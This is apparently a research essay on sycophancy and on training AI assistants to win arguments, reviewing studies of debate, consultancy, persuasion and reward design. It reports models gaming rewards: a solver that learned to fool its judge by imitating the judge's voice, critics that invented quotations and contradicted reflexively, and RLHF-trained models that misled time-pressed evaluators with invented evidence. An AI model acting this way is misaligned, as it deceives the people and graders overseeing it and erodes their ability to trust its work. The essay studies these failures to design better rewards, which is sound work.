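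Training a model on ratings like those in the policy discussions would push it away from the objective chatbot's behaviour, but would not necessarily make it more and more flattering. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic chatbots received significantly better ratings than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

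These results seem to conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, and of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants rated the affirming chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to return to it. Both of those studies, however, compared a flattering chatbot with one that challenged people. All four results make sense if approval peaks at roughly the level of agreeableness ordinary models already have. A company would then get lower ratings for making its model more critical, but would have little reason to add more flattery. Such a peak would not protect users completely, since OpenAI thinks a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons helped make GPT-4o too flattering.

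Asking users about fairness instead of satisfaction probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were about as likely to call the affirming chatbot objective or fair as the critical one. Rathje's participants took disagreement as a sign of bias. A user's rating can't show whether an objection was justified unless the user can check it, and users who can check it might not have needed the assistant.

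### The same disagreement in a different manner

In most of these comparisons, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots differed in both what they said and how they said it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the objective chatbot for disagreeing or for its tone. To test whether treating disagreement as a contest is harmful in itself, an experiment has to keep the substance of the disagreement fixed and change only how the chatbot expresses it.

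For the imagined disputes in their study, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite both the sympathetic and the critical replies in the tone of a close friend, without changing their content. The friendlier wording did not affect whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. So in this setting, a warm tone did not make people miss the criticism or become more willing to accept it.

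Friendly wording did affect how people saw the chatbot. When the wording was plain, people's willingness to return was about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale after the sympathetic reply than after the critical one. Going by the published coefficients, friendly wording seems to have cut this gap to about 0.3, although a change of that size is only just distinguishable from chance. It also seems to have removed the sympathetic reply's advantage in moral trust, which measures whether people think the chatbot has integrity and means well. If this holds up, a developer could use friendly wording to recover some of the approval lost through honest criticism, without weakening the criticism.

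Readers can also tell a chatbot's agreement apart from its fawning or excitement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and worse of those that fawned, and their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. This suggests that an assistant could be enthusiastic about a conversation without endorsing what the user says. However, the participants were judging other people's conversations, and may feel differently when a chatbot contradicts them.

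But a friendly chatbot can still treat disagreement as a contest. The replies Istand complained about were friendly, yet they corrected a claim Istand had not made. Rehani and colleagues' scale would also fail to separate contest from inquiry. "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions" both count against uncritical agreement, so a chatbot that asked about the user's journey before giving an average speed could get the same score as one that simply told her she was wrong.

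The receptiveness that Isley and colleagues studied is closer to what matters, but it hardly raised people's ratings of model-written comments, perhaps because the comments were already courteous. A higher rating also wouldn't show that a reader had learned anything.

The best evidence that contest itself does harm remains Asterhan and Babichenko's experiment on diffusion, in which students learned less when a scripted partner raised the same objections competitively. Style mattered there but made very little difference to people's judgments in the imagined disputes, which is puzzling. One explanation is that competing differs from being unfriendly. Another is that the students had to explain their own ideas, and those with a competitive partner more often left out part of their answer. People who read a single finished reply about an imagined dispute had nothing to leave out. If that is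 right, a combative assistant would do the most damage in long conversations where it depends on what the user tells it. In the example about average speed, only the user knew that she had driven for an hour at each speed, and an assistant that had made her reluctant to explain herself would never have found out.

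## What models learn when they are rewarded for winning

An assistant might pick up competitive habits as a side effect of other training. Some AI safety researchers, however, deliberately reward models for winning arguments, because they think a contest between two models can help a person find the truth. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of what models learn from this reward.

### The debate game

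*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model gains exactly what the other loses.

In their example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either fact, but each model had a reason to look for what the other had left out.

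The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The judge can't count them but can check whether any single number is prime. Alice must also split her total between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after 30 divisions they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check.

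More formally, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing objection y. A judge without a debate can only ask whether some x looks right. A two-step debate asks whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or, in words, whether some answer survives every possible objection. Longer debates add replies to the objections, replies to those replies, and so on. With perfect players, they can settle far harder problems than the judge could check alone.

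All this depends on conditions that may not hold. The opponent must be strong enough to find the flaw in a lie. The judge must be able to settle the last disputed point and be willing to give up a mistaken belief when the argument goes against it. Some evidence must also be impossible to fake, since two models can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that nobody reveals. Irving and colleagues tested the game with handwritten digits, which meets this last condition because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. A program that saw six pixels of each digit identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater chose them.

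The game also treats a change of mind as a defeat. If Alice answers Alaska, hears Bob's case for Bali, and says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bob has refuted Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They accept it because they are interested in fully trained debaters, who would have given the best answer at the start. Their rules let both models give the same answer, and they would have the judge reward a model that shows a question can't be settled. But a user's assistant will often start with an answer that isn't the best one, and it needs to be able to change that answer during the conversation.

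### Early tests of rewarding wins

In 2024 three studies tried the game with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about short stories that the debaters had read but the judges were not allowed to. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

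The study also included consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. The adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Human judges chose the right answer 78% of the time.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of pressure to win by having models write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. A model acting as judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive.

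*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics and science, with models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser throughout. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone.

The researchers point out that an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half of the time is also a weak basis for comparison, since a real assistant usually argues for the answer it thinks is right. They therefore looked separately at cases where the adviser defended its own choice. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether that choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also accepted fewer of the right ones.

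These two studies selected persuasive arguments or told models to persuade. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to win debates, using the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a lone adviser the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Of what the trained adviser quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

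The debaters' rebuttals seem to have contributed little, and most of the benefit of debate came from having both cases to compare. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser, 75% after reading speeches from two advisers who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's case, and 77% with a debate.

### What a critic learned in 2026

The strongest result so far comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In one version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward if the judge rejected the solution.

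Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted remarks that imitated the judge's voice, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward.

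So rewarding wins helped the model to solve problems, but it had worse effects on the critic. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solution had really skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, using capitals for emphasis. In a version where the solver could reply, the critic also began using accusatory language.

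The critic's standard instructions told it to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and criticising only flaws that mattered. A second set told it to make the strongest case against the solution. After training that rewarded winning, critics behaved the same way under either set. Even those told to be honest brokers contradicted solutions reflexively and tried to score points. A developer who rewards an assistant for winning arguments shouldn't expect to undo the effect by telling it to be fair.

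Even the gain in accuracy required a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably end with models fooling the judge in this sort of way unless developers restrict the players.

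It isn't clear that the critic has to be optimized to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques for 28 problems and selecting the ones that did best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge favored reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave almost no further benefit. The DeepMind team, however, got no benefit from critics that did not train alongside the solver. Perhaps a solver learns to get past an unchanging critic over a long training run, and choosing among 20 solutions is too weak a test to reveal this.

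Debate therefore looks more promising as a training method than it did in 2024, at least for mathematics. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit on questions without checkable answers, which debate was meant to handle.

### Persuasion with nobody to answer

A model that argues alone can raise its reward by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much a fairly ordinary training process leads models to do each. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

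Evaluators approved of the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, but the work was hardly more correct. They also became worse at spotting errors. When the reward came from a model based on people's judgments of similar answers, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The models had learned to back wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

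Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone. The evaluators were short of time, which must have made them easier to mislead, but most people who use an assistant are short of time too.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others studied deliberate persuasion by giving chatbots randomly chosen instructions for discussing political issues. The instructions that produced more factual claims were also more persuasive. A chatbot set up for maximum persuasion moved opinions by 15.9 points, but models optimised for persuasion also made less accurate claims.

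Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. If making many claims wins people over, a reward for persuasion favours producing claims quickly and does nothing to discourage false ones. A user who can't check every claim has no easy way to tell which are false.

### Why the case for debate does not carry over

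In the debate game, an opponent of equal ability answers every claim, and a third party who has defended neither side decides. An assistant's user must both find the flaws in the assistant's case and decide whether it holds up, often after committing to an answer of her own. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classifies this setup, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as a consultancy rather than a debate.

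Pressure to win made judges more accurate when models faced an opponent, but it had no effect on judges' accuracy or reduced it when a model argued alone. An assistant arguing with its user is closer to the second case, so the success of debate doesn't support rewarding assistants for out-arguing their users.

Users are also rarely equal opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions in text chats. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the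 groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Word limits also restrained DeepMind's critic, so capping length may be one of the simpler ways to make an argument with a machine fairer.

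Persuading strangers is a different skill from resisting persuasion, and a user may know things that a champion debater doesn't, such as how long she drove at each speed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested resistance more directly. People answered short questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, a difference that was not reliable. When they saw the correct answer after each discussion, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%.

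In that setting, arguing for the truth gave the chatbot only a very slight advantage, which appeared only when people were already very confident of their answer. A chatbot rewarded for winning would have earned about as much reward when it was wrong as when it was right.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant trained to win arguments could still be sycophantic, because a model rewarded when users concede may well learn to praise them.

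An assistant that knows its user is wrong about a medicine needs to convince her, but even then it may not need a reward for convincing people. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared chatbots that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did far worse. Removing the aim of winning made no measurable difference, at least where the facts were strongly on one side.

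### Giving the user a second model

The best reply to all this is that if one assistant is too persuasive, a company could supply a second model to argue the other side. The user would then only have to judge, as in the debate game, so the evidence in favour of debate would apply again.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest test with ordinary people. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the debaters had no advantage from hidden text. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct claim from a pair rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

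This gives the reply modest support. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may only reflect people abandoning mistaken beliefs and choosing more or less at random. The participants also only read the debate. A user who has spent ten minutes defending her own answer may be less open to changing her mind, like the tournament debaters who kept believing in the side they had been assigned.

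To help, a second model also has to know something the user doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired strong models with weaker ones as judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less than it had before and mostly noted that the critic disagreed. People may well do the same when two confident chatbots contradict each other.

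A model that argues against an assistant can also talk a user out of a right answer. Most debate experiments obscure this risk because they make the first model wrong half of the time. Real assistants are right more often. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser chose the right answer on 84% of the questions that involved no hidden text. Suppose a user would otherwise accept everything such an assistant says, and a second model always argues against it. If the second model talks her out of one right answer in ten, she loses 8.4 right answers in every 100, so it must expose more than half of the 16 wrong ones to make up for the loss. The same trade-off arises when a user's doubt makes a model reconsider.

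A critic that can agree does better by that arithmetic. Elasky's critics were free to endorse an answer and had not been trained to win. In the three successful pairings, they made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers and hardly changed how often it rejected right ones. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, without further argument between the two models. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a related arrangement, in which a separate model assists a user who is talking to a persuasive model but leaves the decision to the user.

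A second model can therefore help, but that doesn't justify rewarding the first for winning arguments against its user. Nearly everyone now uses an assistant on its own, without this protection. DeepMind's critic had also almost stopped conceding by the end of training, so a critic trained the same way would be a poor second model, because a user with a right answer needs to hear that it is right.

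## How to reward disagreement that serves the truth

A developer who decides against rewarding an assistant for winning arguments could instead reward it for correcting wrong answers as well as keeping right ones. Other options are to reward it for leaving users with more accurate beliefs, giving the same answer whichever side the user takes, or arguing in ways that help settle the question. A model in training learns whatever raises its score, so the developer also has to ask how the model could earn each reward without getting better at disagreeing.

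### Rewarding both holding and updating

In a hypothetical test of 200 conversations, the assistant is right in 100 and the user merely insists that it is wrong. In the other 100, the assistant is wrong and the user brings good evidence. A stubborn assistant keeps every answer, while a discerning one keeps 80 of the right answers and corrects 80 of the wrong ones. If only keeping a right answer earns a point, the stubborn assistant scores 100 and the discerning one 80, so training favours stubbornness. If correcting a wrong answer also earns a point, the discerning assistant scores 160, while the stubborn one and one that always gives in each score 100.

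The mix of conversations matters as much as the reward rule. If holding firm were right in 180 of the 200 conversations, the same rule would give the stubborn assistant 180 points and the discerning one 160.

Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried a reward of this kind in 2024, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn, so each conversation split into many branches. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. Even a bare "I disagree" could score well if it led back to the right answer. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Most pairs favored resisting persuasion, so the researchers discarded some of these to balance them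 with pairs that favored accepting it.

Half of the conversations in the test were attempts to talk the model out of a right answer, and the other half were attempts to talk it out of a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which Llama-3.1-70B ended up right.

| Training | After a wrong suggestion | After a correct suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
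| **To accept only** | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| **To resist only** | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| **To do both** | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only to resist didn't even make this model better at resisting, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. Such training can also teach a model to invent facts to defend a wrong answer. In one published conversation, the model was asked who, apart from Geoff Hurst, scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. It said nobody, and another model correctly told it that Martin Peters had. After resist-only training, it falsely replied that Peters's goal was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller, whereas after balanced training it admitted the mistake and thanked the other model.

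However, the balanced model doesn't seem to have learned to weigh arguments. In a smaller model with the same training, the researchers could predict 96% of its decisions to switch or stay almost entirely from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Relying on those probabilities works for trivia the model has partly learned, but it would be less useful when the user has information the model cannot have.

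A successor study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), shows the same limit. Tan, Chin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which someone argued for a right or a wrong answer over three turns. On safety questions, training the model only to resist cut the share of valid corrections it accepted from 71.7% to 1.2%. When trained both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones, it still accepted 70.3%, and it abandoned only 14.0% of its right answers, down from 94.2% before training. On academic questions, the model with this balanced training accepted 89.4% of corrections but also abandoned 73.5% of its right answers. A language model had written the true and false arguments in the same six styles, so Llama had little except prior knowledge to tell them apart, and it had answered only 37% of these questions correctly before training.

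Later work has not removed the trade-off. Ma and colleagues often found it even after training on both kinds of example. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 800 medical questions, finding that models tuned for firmness could become harder to correct.

A model could exploit the paired reward by learning only what evidence looks like. If every conversation that calls for updating contains a reference note and every other one contains only doubt, the model can just check for a note. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) illustrates this risk. It scores sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions, but the passages it supplies as evidence are deliberately counterfactual, so a model that keeps the true answer counts as stubborn. This is a fair test of whether a model follows a document, but as a training reward it would teach the model to believe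 any document. Developers should therefore include conversations with convincing but false evidence against right answers, and conversations in which the user is right from the start.

The model could also give a wrong first answer on purpose, because accepting a correction earns as much reward as being right. Developers can prevent this by writing the first answer themselves or by separately rewarding the accuracy of the model's first answer.

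### Rewarding the accuracy of the user's beliefs

An assistant can make all the right choices about its own answers and still leave its user misinformed. A more direct approach is to measure how accurate the user's belief is before and after the conversation, and reward the assistant for the improvement.

One measure of inaccuracy is squared error. If a user gives a claim a probability of b, the error is (1 − b)² if the claim is true and b² if it is false. Suppose an assistant argues against a claim and the user's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the claim is false, the error falls by 0.55, from 0.64 to 0.09. If the claim is true, the error rises by 0.45, from 0.04 to 0.49. A reward for persuasion would be the same in both cases, because the user's probability changes by the same amount.

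The assistant usually doesn't know for certain whether the claim is true. If it thinks the probability is p, its expected gain from moving the user from b₀ to b₁ is:

(b₀ − p)² − (b₁ − p)²

The expected gain is largest when b₁ equals p, so the assistant does best by making the user exactly as confident as it is. In the example, the expected gain is 0.55 − p, so an assistant that thinks the claim is more than 55% likely should expect a loss from persuading the user this far against it.

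Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Simpler rewards lack it. If the reward were the probability that the user gives to the true answer, an assistant that was 60% sure of an answer would maximize its expected reward by making the user completely certain of it. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a reward with a similar component. A model explains which image people would prefer, and its reward is higher if a second model, after reading the explanation, gives the right image a probability well above one half. This improved accuracy, but the component is still highest when the second model is certain.

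In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with a proper scoring rule. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. The model learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that...". Human readers' confidence in their forecasts then matched how often they were right much more closely than with versions trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate.

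This is encouraging, but those readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and they didn't argue with the model. Nobody had a wrong belief to defend. The trained model also tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A developer who used this reward for disagreements would need to ask questions specific enough that a vague answer wouldn't help.

Researchers have also tried the opposite, rewarding persuasion itself. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a model for each rise in the other party's belief. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the final belief and the first one, whether or not the belief is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most.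 Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

An experiment on conspiracy theories shows how little a reward for persuasion would favour the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

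### Misleading people towards the truth

Rewarding accuracy would distinguish between those two chatbots, but it would not stop a model from using bad methods to argue for a true conclusion. When the chatbot without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, fact-checking rated 11.8% of its main claims false. Its users' beliefs still became more accurate on the whole, so the reward would have reinforced this behavior. Those users would also have picked up some false beliefs about other things.

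Checking each claim is not enough either. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories made few outright false claims (5.9%). It still raised belief by 4.6 points, presumably through its choice of facts, though this was much less than the 11.9 points without the instruction. The chatbot arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it. So a developer should reward the assistant for the user's accuracy and also penalize it for false claims. The penalty should make an honest assistant only slightly less persuasive.

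A model could also improve the one belief that the developer measures while distorting others. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) simulated speakers who told a listener what features of various options were worth. Speakers who cared only about the listener's next choice averaged 1.18 points on that choice, while speakers who picked a true statement at random averaged 0.54. When the listener later chose among other options, the first group averaged 0.49, below the 0.54 of the random speakers. To guard against this, a developer can ask users about related questions that the conversation didn't cover, and ask some of them again a few weeks later.

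Measuring real users' beliefs is slow, so most training would have to rely on simulated users, as Band and colleagues did. A model may then learn what convinces the simulated users. Their reward penalized the model for drifting too far from its original version, which limits this problem, and they checked the result with people.

Many questions have no known answer to score a model against. For forecasts, the developer can wait and see what happens. For other questions, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction, a family of methods that score a report by how well it helps predict others' independent reports. Under certain assumptions, a model that deceives alone lowers its own score. This guarantee doesn't cover models that collude, and copies of one model may share an error without colluding. Peer prediction is therefore a weaker guide to the truth than an answer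 key, and it helps little when users know more than any of the models.

### Asking what the answer would have been for the other side

A developer can run a symmetry test without knowing the correct answer. The developer asks the assistant the same question twice, changing only which side the user takes, and compares the answers. Any evidence is the same in both versions, so a difference beyond random variation must come from the user's stance.

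*SWAY*, which appeared in April 2026, turns this comparison into a score:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes, if the user leans towards yes) ÷ P(yes, if the user leans towards no) ]

Suppose a model answers yes to 60 of 100 questions when the user leans towards yes, and to 30 when the user leans towards no. The ratio is 2 and S is about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning made no overall difference. A negative score means the model tended to go against the user, so the test can detect over-correction as well as sycophancy.

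The researchers tested six models on quarrels from a Reddit forum, comparisons of two answers, and contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter. Most scores were positive. On the quarrels, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (a ratio of about 3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about 1.3). The exception on the contested questions was Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored −0.35 when the user expressed certainty. It typically said yes less than half as often to a user who was sure of yes as to one who was sure of no.

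The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction helped some models a little, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user. It had the least effect when users sounded most certain, which is when models deferred most.

A second method worked better. It used ten worked examples to show the model how to identify what the user was suggesting, consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, and only then decide. This brought most scores close to zero. With very certain users, Llama's score fell from 0.56 under the plain instruction to 0.06. Claude Haiku still went against users, scoring −0.37. Some of the improvement may have come from letting the models reason, since the plain instruction allowed them only one word. In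 a check, Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence under the new method.

*SWAY* suggests using the score in training but tests only prompts. As a reward, the score would have an obvious loophole, because a model that ignores its user or always says yes also scores zero. The score also compares totals, so opposite faults can cancel out. If a model sides with the user on 20 questions and reflexively contradicts the user on another 20, its total number of yes answers may not change. A developer should compare the two answers to each question separately, and include questions with known answers and cases where the user has real evidence.

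Testing both sides of an opinion also avoids mistaking a model's consistent preference for sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B to play a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed with various opinions. It agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films but usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so it favoured books rather than the user's view. On cats and dogs, it agreed with the user whichever side they took.

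Buchan then steered the model away from agreement. Where the model had agreed with both an opinion and its opposite, its agreement fell by 89%, but it also became about 20% less likely to agree with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this loss of agreement with facts, because the model hardly ever agreed with false statements even before the steering.

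A model that can write full replies can also pass by telling both users that there are good points on each side. This treats the users equally, but it is useless when the question has an answer. The people in Fisher's experiment who discussed abortion cooperatively similarly became less inclined to think that either side must be wrong.

### Grading how the assistant argues

The last option is to grade the conversation itself. A grader could check whether the assistant restates the user's view in a form the user accepts, names a fact that would settle the matter, and concedes what the user got right. These habits come from methods for handling disagreements between people. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended in 1960 that each side in a debate state the other side's position to that side's satisfaction before replying. Pupils do something similar in constructive controversy when they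 swap sides.

Scientists have a more formal version called adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted. Researchers who disagree plan a study together and try to settle in advance what each result would mean, often with a neutral colleague to help. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising with income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, which meant that both earlier findings were partly right.

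Such collaborations don't always end so well. After an earlier one in 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig still disagreed about how to interpret their findings. These are individual cases, and scientists who volunteer to work with an opponent may be unusually open to changing their minds.

Double crux is a conversational method from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them, then investigate that claim instead. In the average-speed example, the shared crux was how long the car had spent at each speed.

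There is little controlled evidence that the method works. The nearest test is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Looking for a crux probably helps most when a disagreement depends on one fact that people can check, and much less when it rests on many background assumptions.

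### Keeping graders from rewarding a show of fairness

All three habits are easy to fake. When Lee challenged OLMo-2-7B on correct answers, it kept its answer but began its reply by conceding to the user about 80% of the time. A grader looking for phrases like "You're right" would have rewarded it for concessions it hadn't made.

Users' impressions are no safer a guide. Costello's participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them (0.83 versus 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2) and no more biased. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that a speaker wants a particular conclusion. To this listener, a weak argument for the conclusion can count against it, since the speaker would have used a stronger one if it existed. This reasoning protects only listeners who suspect a motive,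 and Costello's participants apparently didn't.

A grader can do better by testing whether each habit achieves its purpose. To check a restatement, it can show the restatement alone to a second model and ask what the user would say about several borderline cases. If the user wrote that some people may sleep badly after coffee and the assistant restated this as a claim about everyone, the second model will predict the user's answers incorrectly. The same check would catch the polite straw men that ChatGPT users complained about.

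To check whether a fact is a crux for the assistant, the grader can ask it to say in advance how each possible finding would change its probability, then reveal the fact and see whether it updates as it said it would. Suppose the assistant gives the user's claim a 30% probability and names a fact that it thinks has a 25% chance of favouring the user. It says it would raise its probability to 90% if the fact favours the user and lower it to 10% otherwise. These figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. If the assistant would stay near 30% either way, the fact isn't a crux for it, even if its offer to check sounds open-minded.

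To teach an assistant when to concede, developers can write some objections that are correct and others that only sound correct, and reward the assistant for conceding only the correct ones. They can then check whether a concession affects the assistant's later answers by asking a follow-up question whose answer depends on the conceded point.

These checks haven't been tested as a training reward, and a model might learn to get past them too. Google DeepMind's solver learned to imitate its judge's voice, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any model as a grader. It would be prudent to use process grades only to choose between replies that are equally accurate, and to have people read a sample of the highest-scoring replies.

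### Questions of fact, judgment and value

The best reward depends on the kind of question. What dose a medicine label gives is a question of fact. Whether to leave a secure job for a start-up is mostly a question of judgment, where some answers are better than others but no one can look up the best one. Whether to report a friend for cheating is largely a question of value, where well-informed people can reasonably disagree.

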